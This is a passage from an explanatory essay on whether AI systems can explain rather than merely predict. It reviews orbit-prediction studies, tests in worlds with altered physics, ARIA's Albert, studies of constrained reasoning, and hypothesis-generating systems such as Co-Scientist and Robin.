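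Levine and colleagues' published results are more modest than a new theory of gravity. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also gave the model examples of programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its training data ends, and asked it to write new ones. One example shifted each letter of a message five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write a program to reverse the shift. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus. This is a small but real inference, and it can't have come from computing manuals, which did not exist when the training texts were written. All the model's other correct programs were equally short or equally close to the examples.

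In April 2026 the group expected to collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Such a model would allow a much better test than Hla's, but it would still be weak by the standards of late 2026. People before 1931 may not have written enough to train a strong model with present methods.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

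Researchers can avoid leaks by generating the training data themselves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting a sun according to Newton's laws, recorded their positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. The training data contained no text about physics. The transformer learned to predict orbits very accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

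They then tested whether it had also found what Newton found, that two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

so that a planet twice as far from the sun feels a quarter of the pull. They trained the network a little further, on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on the planet. A network that already used something like force to predict orbits should have picked this up quickly. Instead its forces were poor, and when a program searched for a formula that would fit them, it came up with nonsense. It also came up with different nonsense for different samples of solar systems.

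The training task did not require the network to use a force. An undisturbed planet keeps following the same ellipse, so a network that has seen enough of the curve can continue it by geometry, much as Kepler could. Vafa and colleagues found the same thing with the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict legal moves tended to treat two positions alike if both positions allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were in different places.

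This is good evidence for Deutsch's distinction between predicting and explaining, because the network predicted almost perfectly and shows no sign of explaining. But it doesn't show that training can never produce explanations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the original network was about the size of GPT-2 and had as many as 20 billion tokens of data, and traces the failure to the network's design. In the follow-up, a network that could use only the most recent inputs did come to represent forces.

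A planet moving along a line shows why this might help. Suppose that it was at position 10 one second ago and is at 13 now, and that its acceleration is −1. Its position a second from now will be

2 × 13 − 10 − 1 = 15

The first two terms continue the planet's motion at its present speed, and the last term adds the effect of the force. A network that is given only the last two positions can't predict by extending an ellipse, so it has to compute the last term to predict well. However, the researchers had to decide in advance that earlier positions don't matter, which is part of Newton's way of explaining motion. They posed the problem and gave a strong hint towards the explanation, and the network learned the rest.

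### Worlds with different laws

A large language model can state Newton's law of gravity because the law appears thousands of times in its training data, so stating it is not evidence that the model can produce new explanations. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise landmark discoveries by rewriting them as puzzles without the technical terms. A model may still match a puzzle to a solution in its training data, so Zhang (2026) changed the laws of physics instead in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*.

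In one of Zhang's worlds, force equals mass times velocity, whereas in ours it equals mass times acceleration. If a force of 10 newtons pushes a frictionless 2-kilogram trolley in our world, the trolley gains 5 metres per second every second, and after three seconds it is moving at 15 metres per second. In Zhang's world it moves at a steady 5 metres per second for as long as the push lasts, then stops. A second world follows Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas.

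A model first read ten or twelve everyday descriptions of what happens in one of these worlds and inferred rules from them. In later sessions, it saw only its own earlier answers. It used them to put the rules into a usable form, predict quantities in new situations, and check its work for mistakes. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 15 runs in each world. A run passed only if every step before the final review succeeded. Six runs passed in the world where F = mv, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

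Six out of 15 is less bad than it sounds, because a model that passes each of three stages 74 per cent of the time will pass all three only 40 per cent of the time. In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would go up or down, but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. In Deutsch's terms, they were better at conjecture than at criticism, since in at least two thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model's review reported none.

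The scoring may also be unreliable. Two language models judged every answer, and a person decided if they disagreed too often, but Zhang found that a judge reliable in one world could be unreliable in another. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists led by a group at Yale University reviewed 250 answers marked wrong in more conventional tests and found only 12 real errors of physics. After they corrected the questions, leading models' scores rose from as low as 30 per cent to as high as 94. Nobody has shown that Zhang's tests have similar flaws, but a model's failure to explain something needs checking as carefully as its success.

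ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the machine makes its own observations, whereas Zhang chose the ones that the models saw. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. Its system, Albert, gives different jobs to copies of a language model. One proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, another chooses which to pursue, and a third carries out the experiment. The cycle then repeats, and a run can last 24 hours.

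With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three of the five. These scores are the best of three runs, so they overstate how well the models usually do. A system that solves a world one time in three has about a 70 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. ARIA also didn't deduct marks for wrong rules, so Albert could add doubtful ones to its theory without lowering its score.

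Even so, no text contained the chemistry world's rules. ARIA set the problem, and Albert found the rules by making its own guesses and testing them. This counts against the view that language models can only repeat or recombine laws they have read. It is less clear that Albert explained anything. Finding a hidden rule shows what happens in a world, but when designers have stipulated the rules, there may be no further reason why it happens.

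### Giving up the obvious answer

Lorentz kept the ether when he could have dropped it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) measured whether language models similarly stick to the answer that comes naturally when the conditions rule it out.

Their simplest problem amounts to working out what is inside a hidden depot that a parcel passes through on its way from a sender to a receiver. With no other information, the natural answer is a single shelf, where the parcel waits. But the solver is also told that the depot has a lever that moves at least one shelf, that pulling it twice puts everything back, that the parcel's own shelf never moves, and that there are at most three shelves. One shelf is no longer possible, because the lever would have nothing to move. Two are not enough, because the second shelf would have no other shelf to change places with.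 So there must be three, and the lever swaps the two that don't hold the parcel. The solver has to add these two shelves without being told they exist. Someone who picked at random from the arrangements that fit the basic set-up would be right 3 times in 25.

Shi and colleagues gave fourteen models problems of this kind, some much longer, with and without the conditions that rule out the natural answer. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer 106 times out of 108 when it was allowed. When it wasn't, they gave the correct alternative 159 times out of 162. Across all the experiments, the fourteen models gave the excluded answer only once in 13,300 attempts.

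That last figure is easy to misread, because a model can avoid the excluded answer and still be wrong. Two older models, which reply without first working through the problem, broke at least one condition in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Other models reached the length limit before they finished. When Shi and colleagues raised that limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four models, the models' correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

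The result refutes any claim that language models cannot abandon a default. Zahavy's claim was about a harder step, in which Einstein worked out the conditions himself, without being told that absolute time was ruled out. Shi and colleagues state that they supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer. Answers to their problems can also be checked without error, and a simple program that tries every possibility solves the smaller problems in about two seconds.

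The apparent conflict with Zhang's finding that models slip back into ordinary physics may come from a difference between the tasks. The conditions about the depot are short and explicit, and the model can refer to them throughout the task. In Decay World, the model had to keep applying a rule it had inferred itself, even though the rule contradicted patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. Scientists with a new theory are more often in a situation like Decay World.

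### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Somebody already knows the answers to all these tests, but in research, machines have been proposing answers that nobody had confirmed. The most convincing recent case before autumn 2026 was again in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had constructed a counterexample, which nine outside mathematicians helped verify.

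张 quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, as calling this a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the model introduced some small abstractions of its own rather than simply searching by brute force, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. His opinion is useful because his own experiment showed a network failing to learn Newton's law. Erdős had posed the problem, the model produced the construction, and people could check it step by step.

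Biologists test new explanations by experiment. Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of a language model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank those that remain. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain packets of genes, which build their own virus-like shells, get into many different species of bacteria. They put the question to Co-Scientist, and within days its top-ranked hypothesis was that the packets pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a packet can enter. The biologists had already confirmed this by experiment but had not yet published it.

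The system could not have read the full answer, but the material the biologists gave it contained much of it. This included a paper the same group published in 2023, which reported that these packets take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to guess that the tails need not all come from viruses in the same cell. That guess is useful, and it explains why something happens, which a rule for predicting orbits does not. But the biologists had chosen the puzzle, supplied the most important clue and done the experiments.

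Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, did a larger share of the work. People chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Robin read the literature, suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. One drug that worked in these tests was an eye drop already used in Japan to treat glaucoma. Tests on cells can't show whether it helps patients.

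In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) describe Co-Scientist's results carefully, referring to hypotheses whose "selected predictions" researchers later confirmed. If a system makes 30 suggestions and an expert picks three, two of which succeed, some of the credit belongs to the expert. To judge the system alone, we would need to test the other 27, and laboratories seldom have the money to do that.

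Zhang argues more broadly that systems like these work within frameworks that people have already established, and do not build theories from observations that nobody has yet interpreted. This is true of Co-Scientist, Robin and the model that answered Erdős. But most human scientists also spend their careers working within such frameworks, and they still create explanations. Penadés's question did not revolutionize biology, and its answer is still an explanation by any ordinary standard.

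### Choosing the question

According to 张, Mullainathan wants researchers to judge future AI scientists by the simplicity of their theories and the range of what those theories explain, as well as by the accuracy of their predictions. His orbit experiment shows why, because the network would have passed a test that measured only prediction. Meanwhile, some teams are building automated systems in which an AI chooses and plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the results lead to new hypotheses.

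Such systems would take over proposing and testing, but people might still have to pose the problem, as they did in all of these cases. 张 concludes that an AI may find an answer easily, but that it is harder to ask a question worth pursuing before any answer exists. Altman's imaginary GPT-8 can explain why it decided to work on quantum gravity, whereas Penadés's group would have to explain why Co-Scientist was given its problem.
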